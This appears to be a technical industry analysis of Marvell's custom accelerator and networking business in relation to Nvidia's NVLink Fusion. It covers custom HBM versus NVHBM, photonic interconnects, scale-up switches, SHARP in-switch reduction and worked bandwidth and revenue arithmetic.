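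Packaging brings the dies and the memory together. The wiring in an ordinary package base is too coarse for the thousands of connections between an XPU and its HBM, so designers put an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, between the chips and the base. The interposer is often one large piece of silicon, which is expensive and hard to make in very large sizes. Marvell also offers a modular version made of thin layers of metal and insulator instead of silicon, in sections that fit under particular dies. For an NVLink Fusion XPU, the package designer must also fit Nvidia's chiplet close enough to the compute die for the UCIe wires.

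### Marvell's custom HBM

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the XPU. In the standard arrangement, the XPU's compute die contains the memory controller, which decides the order of reads and writes, and a PHY, the circuits that send and receive the signals. The standards body JEDEC defines the connection between the stack and the compute die, so a chip designer can buy stacks from different manufacturers.

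That connection is wide and fairly slow. Each HBM4 stack has 32 channels of 64 bits, according to Counterpoint Research, for a total of 2,048 data wires. The circuits for these wires take up valuable space on the compute die.

On December 10, 2024, Marvell (2024) announced a design with fewer and faster wires. For example, 512 wires at 32 gigabits per second per wire carry about 2 terabytes per second, as much as 2,048 wires at 8 gigabits per second. The smaller interface leaves room on the base die for some of the memory's support logic, which can then move off the compute die.

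Marvell claimed savings of up to 25% in silicon area and up to 70% in interface power. Designers could use the saved area for more arithmetic or fit up to 33% more HBM stacks. Six months later, Marvell was advertising 1.7 times the compute area. Both area figures can be right. For example, if the arithmetic circuits filled 36% of a die and gained another 25% of it, they would fill 61%, about 1.7 times as much.

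A memory maker has to build the base die to order, and the stack then fits only chips with the matching interface. Marvell said it was developing custom HBM with the three large manufacturers (Micron, Samsung and SK hynix) and with unnamed cloud customers.

### Nvidia's NVHBM

Nvidia announced a very similar technology, NVHBM, as an addition to NVLink Fusion on August 26, 2026. It also moves the memory controller into the base die and narrows the connection. Nvidia designs the base die and the controller, and memory makers manufacture them. Nvidia plans to use NVHBM in its own future GPUs too, so memory makers can expect more volume from it than from a base die for a single XPU.

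| | Marvell's custom HBM | Nvidia's NVHBM |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | August 2026 |
| Design | Adapted to each XPU | One standard design |
| Memory bandwidth | No percentage given | Up to 30% more |
| Power | Up to 70% less for the interface | 15% less for the HBM |
| Area | Up to 25% saved | Up to 25% more on the compute die |
| Comparison | Standard HBM interfaces | HBM4E |
| Open to | Marvell's custom-chip customers | NVLink Fusion customers |
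| Named customer | None in the announcement | Amazon's Annapurna Labs |

Marvell and Nvidia may be describing almost the same power saving. Marvell's figure is far larger, but it covers only the memory's interface, while Nvidia's covers the whole memory. If the interface used about a fifth of the memory's power, a 70% cut there would reduce the total by roughly 15%.

In its technical post on NVHBM, Nvidia claims that the PHY and its supporting circuits occupy up to 67% less area. Counterpoint Research considers this the only one of Nvidia's claims that outsiders can check, because it follows from the pin count. Nvidia puts the area gained on the main die at 25% in one place and 30% in another. The baseline, HBM4E, is also a problem because it was still at the sampling stage in August, with a launch expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising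 higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

Nvidia also promises 30% more performance per XPU from the combined gains in bandwidth, area and power. A program limited entirely by memory bandwidth would run up to 30% faster from the bandwidth gain alone, but one limited by arithmetic would benefit only if the customer filled the extra area with useful circuits. The promise is therefore reasonable for some kinds of inference, but not as a general figure.

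Nvidia calculates that the power savings would make room for up to 15,000 more XPUs in a one-gigawatt data center with 2,000-watt chips. That is a gain of only about 3%, because one gigawatt could power 500,000 such chips if nothing else used electricity.

The two offers compete for the base die. If a Marvell customer chose NVHBM, Nvidia would supply the memory controller and the design of the link to the XPU. The compute die needs circuits at its own end of that link, so some of Nvidia's technology would probably go there too. Marvell could still design the rest of the chip, but it would lose a part that it promotes as one of its strengths. Counterpoint Research sees NVHBM as Nvidia's way into the custom accelerator business that Marvell and its larger rival Broadcom built.

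Marvell can tailor the memory more closely to a particular XPU. Nvidia can offer a single design that several memory makers produce, which should save customers much of the testing of each supplier's stacks. Nvidia has not said that NVLink Fusion customers must use NVHBM, and the partners did not mention it in their March announcement, so a Marvell XPU could presumably use Nvidia's network with Marvell's memory design.

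Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company, is the first to work with Nvidia on NVHBM. Counterpoint Research expects the work to begin with Trainium4. In its announcement, Nvidia connects Trainium4 with NVLink Fusion but mentions NVHBM only in connection with "future AWS infrastructure designs".

### XPU-attach chips

Marvell uses the term "XPU attach" for custom chips that work alongside an accelerator, such as custom network cards and memory expanders. A memory expander connects ordinary memory to a server over CXL, the coherent standard that runs on PCIe wiring.

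Memory expanders have become more useful as models handle longer texts. A language model keeps a "KV cache" of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and can become too large for the HBM. An operator can then move part of it to cheaper memory. On the May call, Murphy named this as a reason for the strong demand for CXL products, according to Benzinga's transcript.

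Marvell counts these chips separately because a customer can order them without ordering an XPU. Each fills its own "socket", the industry's word for a place in a customer's system that chip suppliers compete to win. By June 2025, Marvell had won 5 XPU sockets and 13 XPU-attach sockets. Converge Digest reported that it was also pursuing more than 50 other opportunities with over 10 customers. Murphy said that a single socket had made up 75% of the market in 2023 and that none would exceed 10–15% by 2028. Having more sockets also makes Marvell less dependent on any one accelerator.

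Marvell expects XPU-attach revenue to reach $3 billion by 2028, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) 2026 Evercore Global TMT Conference summary* (2026). NVLink Fusion could reduce some of these sales. Under the March agreement, Nvidia supplies the network cards and DPUs, so a customer that takes all of Nvidia's parts doesn't need a custom network card from Marvell. Nvidia's parts include no direct equivalent to CXL memory expanders, although the Vera CPU's large memory can serve some of the same purposes.

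### The size of Marvell's custom business

Marvell reports quarterly revenue for data centers and for "communications and other", so it doesn't list custom chip revenue separately. Murphy's statements from May give a rough path for that revenue, starting from about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Marvell's fiscal years end around January 31 of the year they are named for.

| Fiscal year | Custom revenue | Basis |
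|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $1.5 billion | About a quarter of data-center revenue |
| 2027 | At least $1.8 billion | Forecast growth of more than 20% |
| 2028 | More than $3.6 billion | Forecast to more than double |
| 2029 | More than $10 billion | Marvell's target |

Marvell's custom business brought in a little over $400 million in 2024, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Bank of America 2026 Global Technology Conference summary* (2026). If custom revenue is only at the minimum for 2028, Marvell would have to almost triple it in one year to reach the 2029 target.

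Marvell has become more optimistic since May. When the company released its August results, Murphy announced a "significant acceleration" in custom chips from the second half of fiscal 2027, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell CEO pins custom silicon acceleration to second half of fiscal 2027* (2026) reported. At its October 6 investor day, Marvell raised its company-wide revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 to about $20 billion, from $18 billion in August and $16.5 billion in May. It also forecast $70 billion to $90 billion for fiscal 2031, according to KSL's *Marvell raises 2028 revenue forecast on strong AI data center demand* (2026). If custom chips accounted for the entire $3.5 billion increase since May, the minimum for fiscal 2028 would rise to about $7 billion.

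Google could account for much of the later growth. The August agreement covers chips for programs that Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) describes as attached to Google's TPU ecosystem. According to KSL, the agreement could generate up to $120 billion in sales through fiscal 2033 if the companies reach certain milestones. That would average about $18 billion a year, more than Marvell's expected revenue for fiscal 2027. Marvell also gave Google a warrant to buy a stake worth about $12.2 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026).

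### Which XPUs Marvell is known to work on

On the May call, Murphy mentioned a "flagship" XPU that already earns revenue and a second XPU for a new "Tier 1" customer, without naming either customer. Analysts have often linked Marvell's XPU work to Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. YesPress lists Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet among Marvell's hyperscaler customers, but a company on that list could be buying optics or switches rather than XPUs.

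Neither Marvell nor Nvidia has confirmed that any Marvell XPU will use NVLink Fusion. In September 2026, Nvidia listed Marvell among the program's partners but did not name any accelerator that Marvell was building for it. Trainium4 is the most obvious candidate because Amazon has committed to using NVLink Fusion in it and has worked with Marvell before. But Nvidia did not mention Marvell when it described its work with Annapurna Labs on Trainium4 and NVHBM.

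The second XPU is a less likely candidate. It should enter volume production in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), and Marvell has firm orders for that whole year. Given a two-year development cycle, its design probably began in 2025 or very early 2026, before the March partnership. The customer could have chosen NVLink under Marvell's 2025 offer, but Murphy did not connect the chip with Nvidia when he described its progress.

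## What does Marvell supply to connect the accelerators to each other?

Marvell has not announced a product specifically for the NVLink network between accelerators. The phrase in the March 2026 press release, "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking", could refer to a switch chip, optical links, or smaller parts such as retimers and cables. Marvell sells or develops all of these for other networks.

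| Possible meaning | Closest Marvell products | Announced for NVLink? |
|---|---|---|
| A switch chip that handles NVLink traffic | Ethernet, PCIe and CXL switches | No |
| Optical links that carry NVLink signals | Light engines, Photonic Fabric chiplet | No product, but joint research and development with Nvidia |
| Retimers and chips for cables | Alaska E retimer, Alaska A cable chip | No |

Marvell most likely supplies optical links. Marvell and Nvidia have announced joint work on silicon photonics, and Murphy linked that work to scale-up networks on the May call. Optical links also would not compete with the switches Nvidia sells as part of its rack, as a Marvell switch for NVLink would.

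### Retimers and active cables

A fast electrical signal gets weaker and more distorted as it travels along a wire. A retimer is a chip partway along the route that reads the incoming bits and sends them out again as a clean signal. An active electrical cable has similar chips in its plugs, which let copper reach a few meters farther.

Marvell announced new chips for both jobs in October 2026, almost seven months after the partnership with Nvidia began. According to ServerNews' *Marvell представила ретаймер и DSP-чип нового поколения для ИИ-кластеров* (2026), the Alaska E retimer has 16 lanes with 224-gigabit SerDes and a total bandwidth of 3.2 terabits per second. The article lists support for Ethernet, UALink and ESUN, but not NVLink.

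An ordinary retimer would also have trouble with NVLink 6, because it would first have to separate the outgoing and incoming signals on each pair of conductors. Marvell could design a chip that does this, but would need to know the details of Nvidia's signaling.

Marvell's cable business is growing without NVLink. Murphy said on the May call, according to Benzinga's transcript, that three large US hyperscalers had chosen designs from the company's "Golden Cable" program. He expected combined revenue from active cables and retimers to more than double in fiscal 2027. Customers can use these products in scale-out networks and in scale-up networks other than Nvidia's, so the forecast is weak evidence about NVLink Fusion.

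### Why copper runs out of reach

A 200-gigabit lane uses PAM4, a method in which each pulse has one of four voltage levels and so represents two bits. Including the extra bits for error correction, the lane carries about 224 gigabits per second in 112 billion pulses, so the wire has to handle frequencies up to about 56 gigahertz. A 100-gigabit lane needs only half that frequency range.

Copper wiring loses more of the signal at higher frequencies. The current crowds into a thin layer at the surface of the metal, which raises the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more energy. For a cable of length L and a signal of frequency f, the loss in decibels is roughly

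loss = L × (a√f + bf)

The constants a and b depend on the cable, so doubling the frequency multiplies the loss per meter by between 1.4 and 2. If the receiver tolerates the same total loss as before, the cable has to be 30% to 50% shorter. For example, a cable design that works over 2 meters, about the height of a data-center rack, at 100 gigabits per lane would reach 1 to 1.4 meters at 200 gigabits and 0.5 to 1 meter at 400.

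Thicker cables and better receivers recover some of the lost distance, but Marvell says that 200 gigabits per lane is the last generation in which copper will be enough inside the rack. Though Marvell sells optical parts and would benefit from a switch to optics, the SemiAnalysis researchers also think that NVLink 6 pushes copper close to its practical limit. Nvidia's two-way signaling postpones the problem by doubling the data on each wire without faster pulses.

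The growth of scale-up groups is another reason to move to optics. At the Six Five Summit 2026, Marvell's Dave Lazovsky argued that the groups would have to grow from 144 XPUs to about 576, as 张 reported in *AI基础设施撞上“墙”* ("AI infrastructure hits a wall"). Lazovsky's reason was that demand for KV cache memory had grown about tenfold in nine months and a single rack could no longer hold enough.

At 72 accelerators per rack, 576 XPUs would fill eight racks. Some links between the racks would be many meters long, too far for plain copper cables at these speeds. An operator could keep copper inside each rack and use optics only between racks, so larger groups don't necessarily require every link to be optical.

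### Light engines

Glass fiber loses very little light over the length of a data center. The difficult part is the conversion between electrical signals and light, which takes place in a light engine. Data crosses an optical link in these steps:

1. A laser produces a steady beam of light.
2. A driver, which is a kind of amplifier, strengthens the electrical signal from the sending chip.
3. A modulator uses that signal to vary the brightness of the beam.
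4. The fiber carries the light to the other end.
5. A photodiode turns the light into a small electrical current.
6. A transimpedance amplifier (TIA) turns the current into a voltage that the receiving chip can read.

Many links also have a digital signal processor (DSP) at each end to correct distortion. Marvell has long supplied DSPs, drivers and TIAs. In May, Murphy expected the drivers and TIAs alone to reach annualized revenue of more than $1 billion within a few quarters.

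Murphy said Marvell's silicon photonics platform covers the three main kinds of modulator. A Mach-Zehnder modulator splits the beam in two, delays one half and recombines the halves, which then strengthen or cancel each other. An electro-absorption modulator changes how much light it absorbs as the voltage changes. A microring modulator is a tiny ring that picks out one wavelength of light. Microrings take up the least space, but the wavelength they respond to shifts with temperature, which is a problem next to a hot processor.

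### Near-package and co-packaged optics

In most optical links today, the light engine is in a plug-in module at the edge of the equipment. The electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach it, which requires power-hungry SerDes and often a DSP. Near-package optics put the engine on the board beside the chip's package, while co-packaged optics put it inside the package, where the electrical path may be only millimeters long.

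A shorter path saves power but makes repairs harder. A technician can replace a plug-in module in minutes, but if a co-packaged engine fails, the operator may have to replace the whole XPU or switch. Because lasers wear out and work poorly in heat, designers often keep them in a separate, replaceable unit.

Marvell's third-generation light engine carries 6.4 terabits per second and works in either position. In May, Murphy said that several large customers were considering it but named none. NVLink 6 needs 14.4 terabits per second each way, so one accelerator would need at least three of these engines.

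Marvell has field experience with silicon photonics. Murphy said it had shipped more than a million modules for links between data centers and had collected over 15 billion hours of operating data. But those modules are plug-in parts that don't have to work inside the package of an accelerator using a kilowatt or more, so the record is only partly relevant to co-packaged optics.

### The Photonic Fabric from Celestial AI

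In December 2025, Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, a startup that develops optical links for scale-up networks. 24/7 Wall St. (2025) put the price at about $3.25 billion, with $1 billion in cash and the rest in stock. Celestial's owners can receive up to about $2.25 billion more in stock if the business meets revenue targets in fiscal 2029. The purchase closed in the quarter that ended May 2, 2026.

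The first product to use Celestial's Photonic Fabric technology is a chiplet that goes into the package with an XPU or a switch. When Marvell announced the purchase, it gave the chiplet's bandwidth as 16 terabits per second, ten times that of a 1.6-terabit plug-in module. A single chiplet could carry slightly more than NVLink 6 if that figure counts one direction, or a little over half as much as NVLink 6 if it counts both.

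Photonic Fabric uses electro-absorption modulators, which tolerate temperature changes better than microrings do. It also uses simpler SerDes. A conventional SerDes for long copper wires digitizes the incoming signal and cleans it up, which takes a lot of power. In a package, the signal arrives almost intact, so simpler analog circuits can read it.

Lazovsky said that analog SerDes cut the power of a scale-up network to about a quarter of what optical links with conventional SerDes use. Suppose that a conventional optical link needs 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. An XPU that sends and receives 14.4 terabits per second would then need 576 watts for its links:

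2 × 14.4 × 10¹² bits/s × 20 × 10⁻¹² J/bit = 576 W

A quarter of that is 144 watts. The saving of 432 watts would be substantial, even beside a 2,000-watt XPU.

Lazovsky also expects Photonic Fabric to cut a data center's total energy use by more than 25% once operators deploy it fully, which is harder to believe. Cutting link power by three quarters would save a quarter of the total only if the links already used a third of the data center's energy. In the example above, the links use about 22% of the combined power of the XPU and its links, and a smaller share once CPUs and cooling are included. The claim could hold for future XPUs with much more bandwidth, but probably not at NVLink 6 speeds.

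The fourfold figure is also relative to another optical link. In 2025, Marvell claimed a little over twice the power efficiency of copper, so an operator who can still use copper would gain less from switching than the fourfold figure suggests.

Murphy said in May that a large hyperscaler, which he did not name, had chosen Photonic Fabric for the scale-up network of its next XPU. Marvell's December 2025 announcement of the Celestial purchase quoted a supportive executive from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but that does not show that AWS is the customer. Amazon has also committed to NVLink Fusion for Trainium4, but neither company has said that Photonic Fabric will carry NVLink traffic. 24/7 Wall St. associated Celestial's technology with UALink-type networks.

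Nvidia's NVLink chiplet and Celestial's chiplet would be awkward to combine in their present form. Both sit beside the compute die and carry its data out of the package, so a designer would normally choose one for the scale-up network. To use both, the designer would have to send the signals from Nvidia's chiplet into Marvell's optics.

The optics at the two ends of a link also have to match. Murphy told investors that customers would want the same optical parts in the XPU and the switch, especially in the first generation. Marvell can ensure this when it supplies both chips. In an NVLink rack, Nvidia supplies the switch, so Marvell's optics would be of little use unless Nvidia adopted them too.

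Marvell also sells Photonic Fabric as a way to add memory. A separate unit in the data center holds 32 terabytes, about as much as the HBM of 111 Rubin GPUs, and XPUs reach it over optical links. Albertson reported in October 2026 that Marvell was pairing this photonic memory with a 2-nanometer optical SerDes. The unit could relieve the KV cache shortage Lazovsky described, and this wouldn't require a larger group of XPUs, but reading from it would be slower than reading from an XPU's own HBM.

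In May, Murphy forecast about $300 million in revenue from scale-up optics in fiscal 2028, less than 2% of the $16.5 billion in total revenue that Marvell then expected for that year. He expected about half of the $300 million to come from Celestial and the rest from Marvell's own near-package and co-packaged products.

### The joint photonics work with Nvidia

Marvell and Nvidia have not described a joint photonics product. Their photonics work extends Marvell's existing business in DSPs, drivers and TIAs, so it could range from better components for Nvidia's own light engines to a complete Marvell light engine for NVLink.

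Marvell would need less of Nvidia's technology for an optical link than for a switch. A modulator varies the light to match the electrical signal in the same way whether the bits belong to an NVLink message or an Ethernet packet, so Marvell's optical links could carry NVLink traffic without Marvell having access to Nvidia's message formats.

Marvell and Nvidia still need to coordinate the electrical side. The light engine would have to accept the signal from Nvidia's SerDes, and NVLink 6 sends signals in both directions over the same pair of conductors. Either Marvell would have to add circuits that separate the two directions before the modulator, or Nvidia would have to design a version of its chiplet with ordinary one-way lanes for optical use. The companies would also have to agree on wavelengths, connectors and laser power. Neither could settle these points alone, which is a good reason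 for a formal partnership.

The manufacturing may be easier to align. Murphy said Marvell was working closely with TSMC on COUPE for its microring products. COUPE is a TSMC process that stacks an electronic chip on a photonic one, and Nvidia uses it for the optical engines in its own co-packaged switches. Sharing a process would make a common design more practical, though it doesn't mean the two companies' engines are interchangeable.

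### The agreement to buy Lumentum

On November 1, 2026, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum Holdings with Marvell stock. TechPowerUp's reprint of Marvell's December announcement describes Lumentum as a maker of lasers, optical transceivers, optical circuit switches and specialized compound semiconductors. Marvell (2026) described the deal as combining complementary electrical and optical technologies.

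The lasers fill a gap in Marvell's product line. Silicon is a poor light source, so silicon photonics needs lasers made from compound semiconductors such as indium phosphide. Marvell makes none of its own chips, but with Lumentum it would own factories that make these lasers. It could then supply nearly all of an optical link, from the laser to the TIA.

Nvidia listed Lumentum among its partners when it announced its co-packaged optical switches in March 2025. The purchase could therefore make Marvell a supplier to Nvidia's optical networks even if the joint photonics work produced nothing. In that case, Marvell would supply components and Nvidia would still be in charge of the network.

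Lumentum's optical circuit switches come closest to a Marvell switch that could carry NVLink. An optical circuit switch redirects beams of light, for example with tiny mirrors, and never reads the data, so it works with any protocol. But it changes paths far too slowly to route each memory request separately. An operator could use it to rearrange the connections between racks or bypass a failed rack, but the racks would still need Nvidia's NVLink switches to direct individual requests.

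None of this will affect NVLink Fusion systems soon, because the two companies have to operate separately until the purchase is complete, which Marvell hopes will happen by the end of 2027. Murphy said customers had responded well and the companies hardly compete, which should make approval easier.

### Marvell's scale-up switches

Marvell entered the data-center switch business about five years ago by buying Innovium, a startup with very little revenue at the time. It now expects more than $600 million in revenue from switches for scale-out networks in fiscal 2027. Its newest Ethernet design, the Teralynx T100, handles about 100 terabits per second. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) emphasizes the T100's low latency and high radix (large number of ports).

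Radix, the number of ports on a switch, is especially important in a scale-up network. For any two XPUs to be only one switch apart, every switch needs a connection to every XPU. An XPU with 72 lanes could connect one lane to each of 72 switches, and the radix of each switch would then limit the number of XPUs in the group.

Some customers use PCIe switches for their current scale-up networks. Marvell acquired PCIe Gen 6 and CXL 3.1 switches by buying XConn, in a deal that closed in the same quarter as its purchase of Celestial. It also gained a team that it could assign to other scale-up designs. In AllMind's *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*, Murphy forecast about $250 million in combined revenue from Celestial and XConn in fiscal 2028, with about $150 million from Celestial, which leaves roughly $100 million for XConn.

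Murphy said in May that PCIe's limited bandwidth and radix would soon push customers to UALink, ESUN and NVLink for connecting accelerators. A PCIe Gen 6 lane carries less than a third as much data as a 200-gigabit lane.

Marvell had planned a UALink switch with 115 terabits per second of bandwidth for the second half of 2026. At 200 gigabits per lane, the switch has room for about 576 lanes, one for each XPU in the larger groups Lazovsky described. The T100 has room for about 500 lanes at the same speed.

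Like NVLink, UALink lets XPUs read and write each other's memory with loads and stores. Lazovsky considered this inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets, and said that Marvell had already put co-packaged optics on both UALink and Ethernet switches. But Shilov reported in December that Marvell had dropped the native UALink switch in favor of Ethernet-based designs.

On the December 1 earnings call, Murphy explained the decision with a networking industry saying, "Ethernet always wins". Shilov's headline also points to a lack of demand, with companies that had adopted UALink now dropping it. That fits what Murphy told investors in May, that Marvell was betting on several standards and would follow its customers when the time came to choose.

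Cost probably played a part too. Each of these switch chips is about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and a separate design for every protocol would be expensive. Marvell can reuse much of its Teralynx technology in an Ethernet scale-up switch, and Murphy had already said in May that it was doing so for ESUN. UALink over Ethernet keeps the loads and stores but wraps them in Ethernet packets. This loses some efficiency, mostly on small transfers, but lets customers use a more common kind of switch.

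### The case for and against a Marvell NVLink switch

The best evidence from Murphy for such a switch is his remark in May that Marvell could support UALink, ESUN and NVLink. He also said several large customers were working with Marvell on scale-up switches and that each project could bring in billions of dollars over its lifetime. He did not say which protocols those customers wanted.

In his other remarks, Murphy favored Ethernet. When an analyst on the same call asked about the market for ESUN, NVLink and UALink switches, he talked about Marvell's work on ESUN and did not return to NVLink. Lazovsky described the main approaches among Marvell's customers as Ethernet, UALink and one company's private design, and mentioned NVLink only to compare UALink with it.

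Nvidia would also have to share far more with a company that built the switch chip than it does with XPU designers, who can rely on its chiplet. That company would need the message formats, the two-way signaling and the rules for adding up partial results in transit, and its chip would have to work with Nvidia's management software. Nvidia could license all of this but has not announced such a license, and granting one would help a partner replace one of Nvidia's own products.

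The UALink cancellation makes a Marvell NVLink switch somewhat less likely. A native UALink switch was the closest thing in Marvell's plans to an NVLink switch, because both handle loads and stores directly, and Marvell could have used some of the design for either. The cancellation frees engineers who know how to build that kind of chip, but Marvell has said its scale-up effort will now go into Ethernet.

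## What do Nvidia's NVLink switches and cabling do?

Nvidia's NVLink switches pass data between the 72 accelerators in a rack, and a bundle of copper cables called the spine connects the accelerators to the switches. The switches can also add numbers as the data passes through. An XPU with Nvidia's chiplet would use the same kind of switches and cables as Nvidia's GPUs.

### One layer of switches

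The simplest way to connect 72 accelerators is to run a wire between every pair, which takes 2,556 connections. Each accelerator then has to divide its bandwidth among 71 neighbors. At NVLink 5's 0.9 TB/s each way, it could send less than 13 gigabytes per second to any one of them, even when it had nothing to send to the other 70.

With switches, an accelerator can put all of its bandwidth toward whichever neighbor needs the data. In the NVLink 5 rack that Nvidia showed in its August 2025 slides, every accelerator has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips. Each chip has 72 ports, one for each accelerator, so the numbers match exactly:

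72 accelerators × 18 links = 1,296 links = 18 switch chips × 72 ports

Suppose accelerator 5 needs to send a large block of data to accelerator 60. It splits the block into 18 streams and sends one to each switch chip. Every chip has a port that leads to accelerator 60, so each stream crosses only one switch. All 18 links work at once, so the block travels at the full 0.9 TB/s. The same is true for any other pair of accelerators.

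Each link carries 100 GB/s, half in each direction. A chip with 72 ports therefore handles 7.2 TB/s, and 18 chips handle about 130 TB/s. That total counts every byte twice, once when it leaves an accelerator and once when it arrives at another, so the rack can deliver at most 65 terabytes of data per second.

The switches can't speed up the receiving end. If ten accelerators all send data to an eleventh, they have to share its 0.9 TB/s.

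This layout also limits the effect of failures. If a switch chip breaks, every accelerator loses one link, about 6% of its bandwidth, but all of them stay connected. Each of the nine switch trays holds two chips, so removing one tray reduces each accelerator's bandwidth by about 11%. Nvidia says the rack can keep running while a technician services a switch tray.

### NVLink 6 and its lower production speed

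According to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia doubled the number of links per GPU to 36 for NVLink 6, which makes 2,592 links in a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives launch figures of 28.8 TB/s per switch tray, or about 260 TB/s for nine trays.

If each switch chip still handles 7.2 TB/s, a tray needs four chips and the rack needs 36, with 72 ports each (36 × 72 = 2,592 ports). The switches' arithmetic speed also suggests four chips per tray. Nvidia rated an NVLink 5 switch chip at 3.6 teraflops (trillion operations per second), and Tom's Hardware gives 14.4 teraflops for an NVLink 6 tray, four times as much.

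valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 3* also reports that the bandwidth per chip did not change, but puts it at 28.8 TB/s. That is probably a mix-up of units, because 7.2 TB/s in both directions is the same as 28.8 *terabits* per second each way.

In October 2026, Nvidia lowered the NVLink speed of its Rubin GPU from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Its current specifications for the rack list a total of 216 TB/s (72 × 3). Nvidia said the earlier figures were preliminary targets and the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026).

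| | NVLink 5 | NVLink 6 at launch | NVLink 6 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per accelerator | 18 | 36 | Probably 36 |
| Switch chips per rack | 18 | 36 (inferred) | Probably 36 |
| Ports per chip | 72 | 72 (inferred) | Probably 72 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Total for 72 accelerators | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

The long cables in the rack are probably not the only reason for the cut, because ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports the same 17% reduction for the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU system that doesn't need a rack-length spine. But Nvidia may also have wanted one specification for both products.

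It is less clear whether the cut applies to XPUs. Nvidia still advertises the launch speed on its NVLink Fusion page, but its September post about d-Matrix gives 3 TB/s, which now looks more like the real speed than a mistake. XPU designers would therefore be wise to plan for 1.5 TB/s each way.

At that speed, NVLink 6 is 25% faster than the scale-up network of Amazon's Trainium3, which runs at 1.2 TB/s each way. At the speed announced at launch, it would have been 50% faster. In an optical version, two of Marvell's 6.4-terabit light engines could carry one accelerator's 12 terabits per second each way, while the launch speed would have required three.

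### The copper spine

The spine contains about 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of about two miles. The link arithmetic gives nearly the same count. An NVLink 5 link carries 400 gigabits per second each way, and one pair of wires carries 200, so each link needs two pairs in each direction:

1,296 links × 4 pairs = 5,184 pairs

NVLink 6 has twice as many links but sends data both ways over the same pair of wires, so each link needs only two pairs and the total is again 5,184. Two-way signaling therefore let Nvidia plan for twice the bandwidth without thickening the cable bundle.

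Two miles divided among 5,184 pairs gives an average length of about 60 centimeters. Nvidia keeps the cables short by placing the nine switch trays between two groups of compute trays, so no cable runs the full height of the rack. At these lengths, the signal can travel through plain copper without lasers or amplifiers, which saves power and leaves fewer parts that can fail.

Connectors at the back of each compute tray join the accelerators to the spine. Four Rubin GPUs with 36 links each need 144 links. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives their total bandwidth at the launch speed as 14.4 TB/s. A tray with four XPUs would need matching connectors in the same positions to use Nvidia's spine unchanged. A customer accepts this constraint, among others, in return for a finished rack design.

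### Adding numbers inside the switch

An *all-reduce* adds up the partial results of a layer split across accelerators and gives each accelerator the total. Nvidia's SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) technology does these additions in the switches.

Take four accelerators that each hold four partial results:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
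| Accelerator B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accelerator C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accelerator D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Without SHARP, the accelerators can divide the work by column. A collects the first-column numbers from B, C and D, adds its own 1, and sends the total, 6, back to all three. B, C and D do the same for the other columns. Each accelerator sends three partial results and three copies of a total, six numbers in all.

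With SHARP, A sends the switch one request to read the first column. The switch fetches that column's number from each of the four accelerators, adds them and returns the total, 6. A writes the 6 back once, and the switch copies it to every accelerator. Each accelerator now sends its four partial results and one total, or five numbers.

The saving is small for four accelerators but grows with the group. For n accelerators with n partial results each, the traffic per accelerator is

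without SHARP: 2 × (n − 1)
with SHARP: n + 1

With 72 accelerators, that is 142 numbers without SHARP and 73 with it, a reduction of almost half. This is why Nvidia's slides rate the NVLink 5 rack at 130 TB/s for ordinary traffic and 260 TB/s for all-reduce. The 260 TB/s is an effective speed, since the wires still carry no more than 130 TB/s. The launch figure for NVLink 6 happens to be 260 TB/s too, but it measures data on the wires.

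An NVLink 5 switch chip is just fast enough to add one-byte numbers, the smallest it supports, as they arrive. It receives up to 3.6 terabytes per second, or 3.6 trillion of these numbers, and can do 3.6 trillion operations per second.

On the NVLink Fusion page, Nvidia claims "4x bandwidth efficiency" for SHARP with FP8, an 8-bit number format, but gives no baseline there. One plausible reading is that in-network addition halves the traffic and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halves it again. Rounding the partial results to 8 bits makes the total less accurate, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on the model. The XPU also has to support FP8.

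### What mixture-of-experts models need from the network

A mixture-of-experts model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, explain that each expert layer requires two transfers. In the *dispatch* step, each token goes to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts. In the *combine* step, the experts' results go back to where the token came from. Both are *all-to-all* transfers, in which every accelerator may have data for every other.

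A rough calculation shows why a fast network matters here. Suppose that each accelerator handles 256 tokens at a time and each token is a list of 7,000 numbers. The model has 60 expert layers and sends each token to 8 experts per layer, using one byte per number for dispatch and two for combine. Each accelerator then sends, per layer,

256 × 8 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 43 megabytes

This takes about 48 microseconds at NVLink 5's 0.9 TB/s and 430 microseconds over an 800-gigabit scale-out link. For all 60 layers, the totals are about 3 milliseconds and 26 milliseconds. The model has to finish every layer before it can produce the next token, so the slower network would limit each user to fewer than 40 tokens per second, before counting computation time.

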